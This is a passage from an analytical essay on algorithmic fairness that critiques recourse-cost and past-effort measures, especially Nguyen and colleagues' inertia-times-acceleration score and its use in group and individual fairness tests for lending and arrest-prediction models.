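Without the classifier, the measure of required effort depends on how the researcher groups people. In Roemer (2024), *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, the researcher decides which circumstances matter and sorts people into types. A raise that takes a woman past half of all women might take her past only a fifth of the women whose parents, like hers, went to university. Her required effort then falls from 0.5 to 0.2 if the researcher adds parents' education to the list of circumstances.

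Required effort also depends on what everyone else in the group is doing. If many women on $70,000 get raises, the effort required of the next woman changes even though her own job hasn't. A classifier can cause this. Heidari and colleagues simulate people who copy others with better predictions, and each round of copying would alter the ranks. *A Moral Framework* allows for this in its version of Roemer's theory, where each type's distribution of effort is specific to a policy. Required effort is therefore model-agnostic at any one moment, but a classifier used for long enough may change it.

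If no woman in the data earns more than $90,000, a woman on that salary already has the highest rank in her group, so the formula counts a raise to $200,000 as requiring no effort. Heidari and colleagues intended the opposite, since they say that values few people in a group have reached should count as very difficult.

Measuring effort by rank also favours some decision rules over others. Suppose a lender accepts the top fifth of each group by salary. A refused applicant at rank q needs to gain 0.8 − q in rank, which averages about 0.4 in every group. The gap between groups is therefore zero, however far apart their salaries are. Bell and colleagues, who also follow Roemer, propose adjusting selection for people's circumstances, so they would presumably welcome this result. A lender might not, because its loans have to be repaid in dollars. Two applicants with equal ranks but very unequal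 salaries are a fair example of the "apples and oranges problem" that *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) warns Roemer's approach creates.

### Taking the cost over a set of models

The remaining option is to use many classifiers, so that no single one determines the result. If M is a set of acceptable models and r_h(x) is a person's recourse cost under model h, the analyst can take the average,

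(1/|M|) · Σ r_h(x), summed over every h in M,

or the worst case, max r_h(x). A stricter version of the worst case asks for one action that satisfies every model. None of these numbers changes when a lender swaps one member of M for another. Since equally accurate models can differ widely in the recourse they offer, that is a real gain.

The numbers change with M. In the earlier example with P and Q, three rules were equally accurate: one based on x₁, one on x₂ and one on their sum.

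| Set of rules | Average, P | Average, Q | Worst, P | Worst, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2 | 2 |
| Without the x₂ rule | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| All three, with the x₁ rule listed twice | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2 | 2 |

Dropping a rule creates a gap in both the average and the worst case, while listing a rule twice creates one only in the average. A training procedure that keeps producing near-copies of the same model has the same effect as listing a rule twice. The worst case avoids this problem, but a single extreme model can determine it.

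If M is a Rashomon set, the choice of error tolerance also affects the measured cost. Turbal and colleagues prove for linear models that the distance a person must move to satisfy the whole set keeps growing as the tolerance grows. Suppose a model accepts people when w·x ≥ 3, and the best weight w is 1. A person at x = 1 then has a cost of 2, and a person at x = 2 has a cost of 1. If the tolerance lets in weights down to 0.75, everyone has to reach 4, and the costs are 3 and 2. If it lets in weights down to 0.5, everyone has to reach 6, and the costs are 5 and 4. The first person's cost has gone from 2 times the second's to 1.25 times, only because the analyst chose a larger tolerance.

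Averaging has this problem too. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* proves that, with enough data and a small tolerance, models in the set have on average the full extra error that the tolerance allows. An analyst who allows one percentage point of extra error will therefore mostly average over models that are about one point worse than the best.

The analyst usually has to work with a sample of models instead of the full set, and actions that satisfy the sampled models may not satisfy others. Jabbari looked for actions that satisfied 24 linear models, then tried them on 50 new ones. On the German credit data, with a cost limit of 2, the share of people whose action satisfied every model fell from 57 percent for the original models to 35.5 percent for the new ones. On another credit dataset, it fell from 100 percent to zero.

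The results were worse for minimum-cost actions, which define recourse cost. Jabbari computed the smallest change that 12 neural networks would all accept. On the German data, with a limit of 3, such a change existed for 94 percent of people, but it was never accepted by all 50 new networks. Across the six datasets, the success rate on new networks was at most 2 percent. A minimum-cost action stops at the boundary of at least one of the models used to compute it, so a slightly stricter model will reject it. A worst-case cost computed from a few models is therefore likely to be too low for the full set of models.

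The ellipsoid that Turbal and colleagues use requires no list, but it contains only linear models, or neural networks that differ in their last layer. Jabbari found that sets mixing linear models with neural networks were generally harder to satisfy than sets with only one kind of model. The analyst therefore has to decide which kinds of model to include, as well as how accurate they must be.

Accuracy means agreement with recorded outcomes. If those outcomes are old loan decisions, the set will consist of models that approximate the old lender's decisions, and the average cost will reflect that lender's standards. A lender that draws up the set could also leave out models that make its own compare unfavorably. An auditor can guard against that by choosing the outcome, the tolerance and the kinds of model before anyone computes a cost.

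## How to measure effort from a person's history

Required effort concerns a change that someone has yet to make. To measure past effort, an analyst needs records of the same person over several years and some estimate of what held that person back. Nguyen and colleagues combine the two in a single score by multiplying a number for the person's disadvantage by a number for how much their income or arrest record has improved. The idea comes from a philosophical account that treats effort as a kind of force.

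### Effort as force and effort as spending

In *Towards a Definition of Efforts* (2017), Massin reviews how philosophers, psychologists and economists use the word "effort" and finds that few define it. He considers two definitions promising. On the resource account, making an effort means using up or committing something limited, such as energy or attention, to reach a goal. On the force account, it means exerting a force against something that resists, again to reach a goal.

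Massin thinks the two definitions apply to the same episodes of effort, much as physicists can write classical mechanics in terms of either energy or force. But he considers force more fundamental. The resource account can explain why a task is costly, but it leaves out resistance. It also ties effort to fatigue by definition. A being with unlimited energy would never tire, yet it could still strain to lift a heavy weight. People also admire effort partly because it is unpleasant. That makes sense if they admire perseverance against resistance, but it is puzzling if effort is only a cost.

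Nguyen and colleagues apply each point to fairness. Discrimination can be a source of resistance to a person's progress. Someone whose income has risen is not necessarily more tired than anyone else. Admiration for perseverance fits their view that people who grow up poor and then raise their income deserve praise.

These arguments favour a measure that includes resistance, but they don't rule out measuring what people spend. If the two definitions cover the same episodes, an auditor could use records of hours worked, or of the share of income saved, without contradicting Massin.

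The force account is also easier to apply to lifting weights than to earning a promotion. In *Efforts and their Feelings*, Bermúdez and Massin acknowledge that physicists can measure physical forces, whereas mental forces are controversial. They think the account needs a formal theory of forces that would also cover desires, social norms and economic incentives.

### Why inertia times acceleration

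Massin gives no formula for effort, so Nguyen and colleagues borrow Newton's second law:

F_net = m·a.

In physics, m is a body's mass, or inertia, a is its acceleration, and F_net is the total force on it after opposing forces cancel. In the analogy, m stands for disadvantages beyond a person's control and a stands for the change in their record. If two people make the same progress, the one with greater disadvantages must have made more effort.

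For Massin, however, the intensity of an effort is the part of the force that the resistance cancels, not the net force. Suppose someone pushes a crate with a force of 10 against a resistance of 8. The intensity of the effort is 8, while m·a measures the net force, which is 2. If the resistance rises to 10, the crate stays where it is, and the intensity is 10 although m·a is zero.

People often work hard just to stay where they are. A worker whose employer cuts her hours may take a second job and earn the same income as before. Nguyen and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming no friction.

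Massin (2024), in *The nature and difficulty of physical efforts*, gives a version of the account that fits the formula better. He distinguishes the magnitude of an effort, the whole force exerted, from its intensity. He also suggests that inertia may count as a resisting force, although he calls this a difficult issue. If it does, a push against inertia alone is a resisted effort, and m·a can represent it. But his definition still includes efforts to keep something at rest, which m·a can't represent.

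Acceleration is also a measure of success, and Bermúdez and Massin point out that success often doesn't match effort. If one person applies for 200 jobs without getting any, and another with better skills or contacts gets the first job they apply for, only the second person's income accelerates.

### Computing acceleration from income

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a person who earns $60,000 in the first year, $90,000 in the second and $100,000 in the third. Income rises by $30,000 and then by $10,000. If income is treated as position, its acceleration is the change from the first rise to the second, or −$20,000. This would imply that the person's effort was negative, even though their income rose every year.

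They avoid this result by using cumulative income:

1. The running totals are $60,000, $150,000 and $250,000.
2. The velocities, or differences between successive totals, are $90,000 and $100,000.
3. The acceleration is the difference between the velocities, +$10,000.

Position is now the total earned so far, velocity is annual income, and acceleration is the change in annual income, so an ordinary pay rise counts as acceleration.

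The calculation leaves out the $30,000 pay rise between the first and second years, because the running totals give no velocity for the first year. Someone who earned $150,000, $90,000 and $100,000 would also have an acceleration of +$10,000, even though their pay fell by $50,000 overall.

The same thing happens with the four years of data that Nguyen and colleagues use. If x₀, x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the annual incomes, the velocities are x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the average acceleration is

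A_avg = ½·[(x₂ − x₁) + (x₃ − x₂)] = (x₃ − x₁)/2.

The score depends only on income in the second and fourth years, because the first year drops out and the third cancels. In the household data, which run from 2019 to 2022, those years are 2020 and 2022. A household that earned $80,000 in 2019, fell to $50,000 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and was back at $80,000 by 2022 has an average acceleration of +$15,000. A household that earned $80,000 throughout has an average acceleration of zero.

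Starting the running total from zero before the first year would fix this. There is then one more velocity, the average becomes (x₃ − x₀)/3, and both households have an acceleration of zero.

### From acceleration to an effort score

Nguyen and colleagues do not multiply m by A_avg directly. They first pass A_avg through the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

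E = m·σ(A_avg), with income in units of $10,000.

If a household's annual income rises by $20,000 between the second and fourth years, A_avg is 1 and σ is 0.73. σ is 0.5 if income stays the same and 0.27 if it falls by $20,000.

The sigmoid solves a problem with negative accelerations. Without it, if two people's incomes fell by the same amount, the more disadvantaged person would get the lower score, which is the opposite of what Nguyen and colleagues intend. The sigmoid also pulls extreme values together, so more people have similar scores and the groups are easier to compare.

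But it makes the choice of unit important. In units of $1,000, the $20,000 rise would give a σ of 0.99995. In units of $100,000, it would give 0.52, barely more than no rise would give. The smaller unit would put σ close to 1 for any substantial rise, while the larger one would leave m to determine most of the score. Newton's law doesn't determine which unit to use.

For arrests, where a fall is the improvement, the formula is reversed:

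E = m·[1 − σ(A_avg)].

*How to Make Critical Decision-Making Systems Fairer and Build Trust in AI* (Robinson, 2024), a University of Maryland article about an early stage of the project, quotes one of the researchers on the case this measure should capture. Two people each have ten arrests, but one person's arrests are becoming more frequent and the other's less frequent. If, for example, their annual arrests are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, 3, 2, 1, then with m = 1 the first person scores 0.27 and the second 0.73, so the formula separates them as intended.

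This measure does not distinguish between people whose records are steady. A defendant with no earlier arrests in any of the four years scores 0.5, and so does one with five arrests every year. Both score lower than the person who went from four arrests to one.

### Inertia from childhood poverty rates

Nguyen and colleagues would like to base m on each person's childhood, for example on whether the family lived below the poverty line. Neither of their datasets has this information, so they use race instead, which they call an imperfect proxy. They divide each racial group's 2012 childhood poverty rate in the United States by the highest group's rate, 39 percent. The table shows the resulting values of m and the effort scores they produce for three changes in annual income between the second and fourth years.

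| Group | Poverty rate | m | Falls by $20,000 | Stays the same | Rises by $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 13% | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Asian | 14% | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Pacific Islander | 25% | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| American Indian | 36% | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Black | 39% | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

Since σ is always below 1, E is always below m. A White household therefore scores below 1/3 however fast its income rises, while a Black household with a flat income scores 0.5. Even a Black household whose income falls by $20,000 scores higher than a White household whose income rises by $20,000.

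The arrests formula has the same ceiling. A White defendant who goes from six arrests in the second year to none in the fourth scores 0.32, while a Black defendant whose arrests rise from one to two scores 0.38.

The version Nguyen and colleagues published at the AIES conference has the same formulas and poverty rates, so these results apply to it too.

These scores are open to question even if one accepts that Black Americans face greater obstacles on average. When one group's poverty rate is three times another's, the formula assigns three times the inertia to every member of that group. A White person who grew up poor gets an m of 0.33, and a Black person from a rich family gets 1. If m were based on 1 plus the poverty rate, it would be 0.81 for White people and 1 for Black people. A White household whose income rose by $20,000 would then score 0.59, ahead of a Black household with a flat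 income.

The poverty rates are also from the wrong period for most of the people in the data. Anyone who was a child in 2012 was no older than 28 in 2022.

### Effort-aware group fairness

Nguyen and colleagues use the scores to check whether a model treats groups equally once it compares people who have made similar efforts. They call this effort-aware group fairness and write it as

Ŷ ⊥ G | E,

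which means that the prediction Ŷ does not depend on the group G among people with the same effort E. (They also use E in a test of individual fairness.)

The data are again the 704 households from the Federal Reserve survey (the Survey of Household Economics and Decisionmaking, or SHED), with each household's answers linked across the four years. The survey records income in ranges, and the analysis uses the bottom of each range, so a household that stays in the same range appears to have a flat income.

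They then sort the households into effort bins 0.1 wide. Within each bin, they calculate the average risk a model predicts for each group and divide the lowest average by the highest. A ratio of 1 means the groups have the same average predicted risk. They leave out any group with fewer than ten households in the bin, but some averages may still be unreliable because they can come from as few as ten households.

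The models are supposed to predict whether a household missed a credit card payment. But survey respondents reported how often they carried an unpaid balance, and Nguyen and colleagues count anyone who did so at least once as having missed a payment. That includes people who made every minimum payment on time but did not clear the balance.

Before taking effort into account, they found the following ratios.

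| Attribute | Random forest | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Age | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The random forest is the best of the three, or tied for best, on every attribute. Among households with similar effort scores, it remains the fairest by race and age. But in the 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.6 bins, it is among the least fair by sex, while XGBoost is the fairest by sex in the highest bin. Nguyen and colleagues worry that unequal treatment at this level could discourage people from making an effort. They suggest that an auditor who prioritizes equality between the sexes might choose XGBoost instead.

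#### Who is in each bin

The next table uses the formula to give the change in annual income between 2020 and 2022 that would put a White or a Black household in each bin.

| Effort score | White households | Black households |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | From a fall of $17,000 to a rise of $8,000 | Fall of $28,000 to $44,000 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | Rise of $8,000 to $44,000 | Fall of $17,000 to $28,000 |
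| 0.3 to 0.4 | Rise of more than $44,000 | Fall of $8,000 to $17,000 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | None | Fall of less than $8,000 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | None | From no change to a rise of $8,000 |

No White or Asian household can score 0.4 or more, so of the five groups in the earlier table, only Black, American Indian and Pacific Islander households can be in the two bins where the random forest did badly. Most of the Black households in those bins would have had fairly steady incomes, and some would have had falling ones. The result is a warning about how the model treats men and women in these three groups, but it is not evidence about high-effort households in general, because the White households with the largest pay rises are all in lower bins.

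The racial comparisons have a related problem. A White household with a steady income scores 0.17, and a Black household gets that score only if its income has fallen by about $32,000. A model that ignored race and gave higher risks to households with falling incomes would predict a higher risk for the Black household, lowering the model's fairness ratio. Equal predictions might be right if m measured each household's disadvantage accurately. If m is only a rough proxy, a low ratio could result from the proxy as much as from the model.

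In the published figure, the comparison by race stops at the bin that begins at 0.3, while the comparison by sex continues to the bin that begins at 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues explain that some bins have too little data. More data would not make it possible to compare White and Black households above 0.4, because the formula excludes White households from that range.

The bins also ignore how much people earn. A household with a steady $20,000 a year has the same score as one of the same race with a steady $200,000. If the women in a bin earn less than the men, a model may predict a higher risk for them because of their income, and the test would not distinguish this from other causes.

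Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis on Maryland court records, using three models that predict arrests for violent offences. A decision tree had the best overall ratios for race, sex and age. LightGBM, another method that combines many trees, had better ratios for sex in most bins above 0.3. Racial differences were generally smaller in the higher bins, which they consider the right incentive. This may be partly because White defendants cannot appear in those bins, so the comparison covers fewer groups.

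A model could pass the test without rewarding effort. The test requires equal predictions for different groups at each level of effort, but doesn't restrict how predictions change from one level to the next. A model that predicted higher risk for people with higher effort scores could pass, as long as it did so equally for every group. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and say that whether more effort should bring better outcomes raises unsettled questions about meritocracy.

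### Whether the score depends only on personal history

Nguyen and colleagues want effort to be model-agnostic and to depend only on personal history. Their score, E, meets the first requirement because it is computed from past incomes, which replacing a classifier today does not change.

The score does not meet the second condition because the value of m describes a racial group, so two people from different groups can have identical histories and different scores. Whether using race in this way violates procedural fairness is a separate question. The rest of the score comes from the person's own record, but what that record shows depends on the analyst's choices and other people's actions.

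#### Features and luck

The two people with identical CVs show how much the choice of feature matters. One inherited $25,000, and the other saved it in equal amounts over six years. A savings balance is already a running total, so its velocity is the amount added each year. The saver's velocity is constant, so the acceleration is zero and σ is 0.5. If the heir received the money in the fourth year of the data, the acceleration is $12,500 and σ is 0.78, so the formula gives more credit for the inheritance than for the saving.

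σ also depends on when the inheritance arrived. It would be 0.22 if the inheritance arrived in the second year, and 0.5 if it arrived in the first or third. Measuring income instead of savings would give a more sensible answer here, because the saver also worked her way up from a much lower wage and the inheritance would not count as income.

Income also depends on luck. SHED records household income, so a respondent's score can rise because a partner found a better job. It can also fall because someone retired, as one participant noted when Nguyen and colleagues asked people to compare income histories.

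#### Policing and prison

An arrest record depends on the police as well as the person. Suppose someone behaves the same way for four years, but the police double their patrols in the neighbourhood and the person's arrests go from one in the second year to two in the fourth. With m = 1, the effort score falls from 0.5 to 0.38.

Robinson reports that the researchers thought of inertia partly in these terms, giving disproportionate false arrests of African Americans as an example. They also considered including convictions, the type of crime, community service and constructive activities in prison, but the final formula uses only arrest counts and the poverty rates. A higher m raises the scores of all Black defendants by the same factor, but it cannot correct an individual's record for arrests that should not have happened.

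Prison can raise the score because someone serving a sentence is unlikely to be arrested. A person with three arrests in the second year who spends the fourth year in prison would have a σ-based factor of 0.82, the same as someone who stopped offending.

#### Earlier decisions

A lender's past decisions also affect people's histories. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, use "effort" to mean recourse cost and point out that applicants who face a higher cost are less likely to reverse a refusal. The refusal may also deprive them of the money they need to become more creditworthy, and lending decisions affect the data available for later models.

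Required effort can therefore affect the record that an analyst later uses to estimate past effort. Suppose two people of the same race each earned $60,000 in 2020 and applied for a loan to buy a van. The lender's classifier accepted one, who used the van to expand a business and earned $80,000 in 2022. It refused the other, who still earned $60,000 in 2022. With the same m, the first person's effort score is 46 percent higher than the second's, even if they worked equally hard. If the lender had used a different classifier in 2020, the scores in 2022 might have been reversed.

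The score thus depends on earlier classifiers, though not on the one under examination. This matters most when the same lender made the earlier decisions, because a test based on E could then count the effects of the lender's past refusals as a lack of effort.

An earlier refusal was an obstacle outside a person's control, so an analyst could count it as part of that person's inertia. But some refusals are justified, and to decide which ones to count, the analyst would have to judge whether the old classifier was fair.

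#### Choosing a favourable window

Nguyen and colleagues warn that someone could choose the time steps or the inertia features to make an unfair model look fair. This would not be difficult, because σ can change a lot when the data window moves by one year. Suppose a household earned $50,000 in 2018, $70,000 in 2019, $50,000 in 2020 and $60,000 in both 2021 and 2022. Its σ is 0.38 with data from 2018 to 2021 and 0.62 with data from 2019 to 2022. An auditor can reduce this risk by fixing the years, features and units before seeing any results.

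### The defence of the force model as a metaphor

Nguyen and colleagues describe their model as a "productive metaphor" that could start a debate about better measures, and do not claim that effort is literally a force. They accept that a concept from physics has inherent limits when applied to human behaviour. They also point out that some psychologists already describe effort as a driving force that matches the demands of a task, and that criminologists already use "acceleration" for an increase in how often someone offends.

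This is a reasonable defence of the basic idea, because current figures alone cannot distinguish between two people with identical CVs. The cited research also gives some support to each part of the formula. Criminologists study how offending changes over time, and childhood poverty is associated with lower adult earnings and more convictions for violence.

The metaphor is less useful for justifying the numbers, since it gives no reason why a Black household should have three times the inertia of a White one, or why $10,000 is the right unit of income. These choices determine which households share a bin, so they can affect which model an auditor recommends.

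Nguyen and colleagues call for datasets with more information about individual disadvantages, such as disability and childhood poverty. Such data would remove the need to use race as a proxy, but the formula would need adjusting. If m were 1 for people who grew up poor and 0 for everyone else, anyone who didn't grow up poor would have an effort score of zero whatever they did. An auditor could give m a minimum value above zero, or drop the multiplication and compare people who have similar backgrounds as well as similar changes in income. The second option needs more data, but the auditor doesn't have to decide how much weight to give a poor childhood relative to a rise in income.

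## How to use effort in a test of individual fairness

An effort score does not by itself determine how a lender should treat anyone. One way to use it is to build it into the distance d in Dwork's test, D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y), which limits how differently a lender may treat two people. Nguyen and colleagues do this with past effort and argue that recourse cost cannot be used this way. There is a better reason than theirs to keep recourse cost out of d.

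### What the test asks of the distance

The formal requirements are light. Dwork and colleagues ask only for a number that is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is zero between a person and themselves. When a classifier h gives each person a probability of acceptance, *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (2018) writes the test as

|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

The harder requirement is that d must express which people are similar in the ways that matter for the task. In lending, these might be people who are about equally likely to repay. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) treats deciding who is similar as a legal and ethical matter, separate from training a classifier.

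Someone therefore has to fix d before judging the classifier. Dwork and colleagues express "fundamental skepticism" towards the company that wants to classify people. In their framework, the company can pursue its own goals only within the limits that d sets. A company that chose its own d could place any two people far apart and then treat them as differently as it liked.

The distance can also use information that the classifier never receives. For example, an auditor with several years of an applicant's records can include past effort in the distance, even if the lender has only the current figures.

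Dwork and colleagues also consider adjusting the similarity metric d when groups have had unequal access to resources. The strongest members of a disadvantaged group would then count as similar to the strongest members of the other group, even if their records differ. They compare this to adding points to disadvantaged students' test scores in college admissions. Counting effort in d has a similar motive.

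### Where the distance could come from

In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) calls the need for a distance between people the most significant barrier to using individual fairness in practice, and proposes getting that distance from a fair-minded expert. People find it hard to give consistent numerical distances, so the expert mostly answers an easier question, whether person a is more like b or more like c.

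The procedure picks a reference person r and uses the easy questions to put everyone else in order of their distance from r. The expert then gives exact distances for a few of them, which is enough to estimate the rest. The estimated distance between any two people x and y is

|d(r, x) − d(r, y)|.

The estimate never exceeds the true distance, so a classifier that passes the test with the estimate would also pass with the true distance. But the estimate can be much too small. If two people are both 0.3 from r, the estimate is zero, although they could be as much as 0.6 apart. Using several reference people and taking the largest estimate for each pair reduces the problem.

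Ilvento's main results assume that the expert never gives inconsistent answers. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, allow for mistakes, which they assume are more common when the choice is close. In their model, the probability that the expert judges i to be more like k than like j is

exp(d²(i, j)) / [exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))].

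If the squared distances are 2 to j and 1 to k, the expert correctly chooses k 73 percent of the time. The algorithm looks for the weights on people's features that best explain the answers. Its estimate provably approaches the true distance as the number of people grows, if the true distance has the assumed weighted form and the answers follow the model.

These methods can reproduce an expert's view of who is similar, but they cannot show that the view is right. Fish and Stark (2022), in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, compare the dispute over d to the philosophical debate about when people are responsible for the differences between them. The two people with identical CVs raise this issue. Fish and Stark's own objection would hold even if everyone agreed on d, because an employer that treats everybody equally badly would still pass the test.

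### Whether recourse cost could supply it

Nguyen and colleagues argue that recourse cost could not serve as the measure of similarity in a test of individual fairness, because two people with similar recourse costs have both been refused and so pass the test automatically. They put this argument in an appendix to the AIES version of their paper, but the proceedings omit the appendix, so the published text does not correct the slip in the earlier wording.

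The argument holds only for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a lender accepts anyone with a score of at least 0.5 and refuses two people with scores of 0.1 and 0.4. Their scores differ by 0.3, so they fail a test that compares scores if d is 0.2. Nguyen and colleagues compare predicted risks in their test, so two refused applicants would not automatically pass it either.

For yes-or-no decisions, the objection points to a real gap. A pair of applicants can fail the test only if the lender accepts one and rejects the other, but a recourse-based distance does not exist for such pairs. Fang and colleagues avoid the gap by comparing average costs among rejected applicants only. This works for groups, but it does not provide a distance between an accepted applicant and a rejected one.

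An analyst could give accepted people a recourse cost of zero, as some group measures do, or use a signed distance to the boundary, which is positive for refused people and negative for accepted ones. In the table below, every applicant earns $75,000, the lender requires savings of $30,000, and d is the difference in cost, in units of $10,000.

| Savings of the two people | Decisions | d with accepted people at zero | d with signed distance |
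|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 and $29,000 | Both refused | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $29,000 and $31,000 | One refused, one accepted | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| $31,000 and $39,000 | Both accepted | 0 | 0.8 |

Both repairs make the test usable but very strict near the cut-off. The second pair receives opposite decisions, so D is 1 and the pair fails under both repairs. With accepted people set at zero, the lender could pass only if it had no applicants with savings between $20,000 and $30,000. With signed distance, it would need a gap of $10,000 between the best-placed person it refuses and the worst-placed person it accepts. The result would depend mostly on whether any applicants were near the cut-off.

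A lender with a sharp cut-off fails the test under any distance that puts people on either side of the cut-off close together, which is one reason Dwork and colleagues use randomised decisions. The lender could pass by making the chance of a loan rise gradually with savings. There would then be no single boundary, so someone would have to decide what chance of a loan counts as acceptance before computing a recourse cost.

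The two repairs treat accepted people differently. Setting their cost to zero puts them all at distance zero from one another, so a lender that uses scores would have to give them all the same score. Signed distance avoids this, but for an accepted person it measures a safety margin (how much they could lose before the lender refused them) rather than effort. It also fits poorly with a cost function for actions, since losing $5,000 of savings usually takes no effort.

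### The problem of circularity

A more serious objection is that both repairs still take d from the classifier under examination. This is easiest to see with a linear score. Suppose a lender scores people by w·x and accepts those who reach a cut-off t. A refused person's straight-line distance to the boundary is (t − w·x) / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector w. For two refused people, the difference in recourse distance is

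d(x, y) = |w·x − w·y| / ‖w‖.

The numerator is the difference between their scores, which is also the D in the test. If ‖w‖ is at most 1, d is at least as large as D, and every pair of refused people passes. If ‖w‖ is greater than 1, every pair of refused people with different scores fails. With signed distance, the same holds for all pairs, including those with accepted people. The result depends on the length of w, not on which features the lender uses.

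A lender could therefore pass the test with a score based only on a proxy for race. Let z be the share of White residents in an applicant's neighbourhood, and suppose the score is 0.8·z with a cut-off of 0.5. Two applicants have the same income, savings and history, but one lives where z is 0.1 and the other where it is 0.5.

1. Their scores are 0.08 and 0.40, so D is 0.32.
2. Their distances to the boundary are 0.42 / 0.8 = 0.525 and 0.10 / 0.8 = 0.125, so d is 0.40.
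3. D is smaller than d, and the pair passes.

The verdict can also change with the units. If the lender recorded half of z and doubled the weight to 1.6, every score and decision would stay the same, but d would fall to 0.20 and the pair would fail.

The recourse distance resembles Ilvento's estimate, with the decision boundary in place of the reference person. It has a similar guarantee, since the difference between two people's distances to the boundary never exceeds the straight-line distance between their features. A classifier that passes the recourse version would therefore pass a test based on straight-line distance. But this is reassuring only if straight-line distance expresses relevant similarity. Two applicants who differ only in their neighbourhood should arguably be at distance zero, and a guarantee based on a distance that includes neighbourhood doesn't ensure that they are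 treated alike.

#### Scores that are not linear

A classifier with a nonlinear score can fail a test that uses distances to its own boundary. Logistic regression passes w·x through an S-shaped curve whose slope is at most 1/4, so all pairs of refused people pass if ‖w‖ is at most 4. If ‖w‖ is 10, two refused people who are 0.05 and 0.25 from the boundary have scores of about 0.38 and 0.08. The scores differ by 0.30 and the distances by only 0.20, so the pair fails.

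A decision tree can fail the test by a wider margin. Suppose it gives one refused applicant a score of 0.1 and another 0.4, and each could reach an accepting branch at a cost of 0.2. Their recourse distance is zero, so the test requires equal scores, but their scores differ by 0.3.

Failing in this way shows that the lender's scores do not match the distances to its own boundary. It is not evidence that the lender treats relevantly similar people differently, because nobody outside the lender has said which people are similar. The distance also changes with the classifier. In the earlier example, P and Q are at distance 1 under the x₁ rule, 0 under the rule on the sum, and 1 under the x₂ rule.

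There are ways other than recourse to let a learning system define similarity. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) notes that several earlier papers use the learning algorithm's own objective as an implicit similarity metric. The study instead collects human judgments about predictions of reoffending and tries to use them to learn a distance metric.

#### Fixing the endpoint in advance

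The test is circular because it measures effort to the boundary of the classifier being tested, so an auditor could avoid the circularity by choosing another endpoint. A regulator could publish a reference classifier before seeing the lender's, or measure the effort a person would need to become likely to repay. The lender could not change this effort by retraining its model. The effort could also be measured for people the lender accepts, because the endpoint would no longer be the lender's decision.

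This distance would still have the flaw that Ilvento describes, since two very different people can be equally far from the same endpoint. The regulator would also have to defend its choice of endpoint. But neither of Nguyen and colleagues' objections to recourse would rule out measuring required effort this way, unless one also accepts that effort must depend only on a person's history.

### Effort-aware individual fairness

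Nguyen and colleagues build d from past effort and a person's total over four years. For two people i and j, the distance is

d = √(α·[E_i − E_j]² + (1 − α)·[S_i − S_j]²).

E is the effort score based on inertia and acceleration, and α is its weight. S is the person's total income or number of arrests, mapped to the range 0 to 1. For income, S = 2σ(total / $200,000) − 1. A household that earned $200,000 over the four years has an S of 0.46, and one that earned $400,000 has 0.76. The curve flattens as income rises, so a given gap in income changes S more among poorer households.

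They then score each pair by how far it breaks the rule:

F = 1 − max{0, D − d}.

D is the difference between the two people's predicted risks. If D is within the limit, F is 1. Otherwise, F is 1 minus the amount by which D exceeds the limit. A model's overall score is the average of F over all pairs. The 704 SHED households form about 247,000 pairs.

The formula for d can produce odd results because E includes a multiplier based on race. In each pair below, both households earned $200,000 in total, so only E can differ. A "rising" household earned $40,000, $50,000, $50,000 and $60,000 in successive years, a "falling" one earned the same amounts in reverse order, and a "steady" one earned $50,000 every year. The two parts of the distance have equal weight.

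| Pair | d |
|---|---|
| Black household, rising; Black household, falling | 0.17 |
| White household, rising; White household, falling | 0.06 |
| Black household, steady; White household, steady | 0.24 |

The formula gives a much smaller distance between White households with opposite trends than between Black ones. The greatest distance is between the two households with identical incomes.

This last distance is meant to recognise that the Black household probably faced greater obstacles. But d is the same in both directions, so it allows a model to favour either household. The pair would pass even if a model predicted a risk of 0.30 for the White household and 0.53 for the Black one. Because the multiplier depends on race, the test can permit a racial difference in predictions for people with the same record.

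The adjustment that Dwork and colleagues describe instead counts people from different groups as more similar when they have similar standing within their groups, so it requires more equal treatment across groups. To protect people who overcame disadvantages, an auditor could use that adjustment or add a separate rule that greater effort must never lead to a worse score.

#### Results

Nguyen and colleagues calculated the scores with equal weights, and again with weights from an experiment on how people judge similarity.

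| Data | Model | Equal weights | Weights from the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHED | XGBoost | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| SHED | Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| SHED | Random forest | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Maryland court records | Logistic regression | 0.928 | 0.929 |
| Maryland court records | Decision tree | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| Maryland court records | LightGBM | 0.951 | 0.951 |

The test can give different results for different models, even though the inputs to d don't depend on the model. For XGBoost, the difference in predicted risk exceeded the limit by 0.20 on average, counting pairs within the limit as zero. Random forest did best on this test on the survey data, but logistic regression was the most accurate, at 72 percent compared with 66 percent for random forest and 64 percent for XGBoost.

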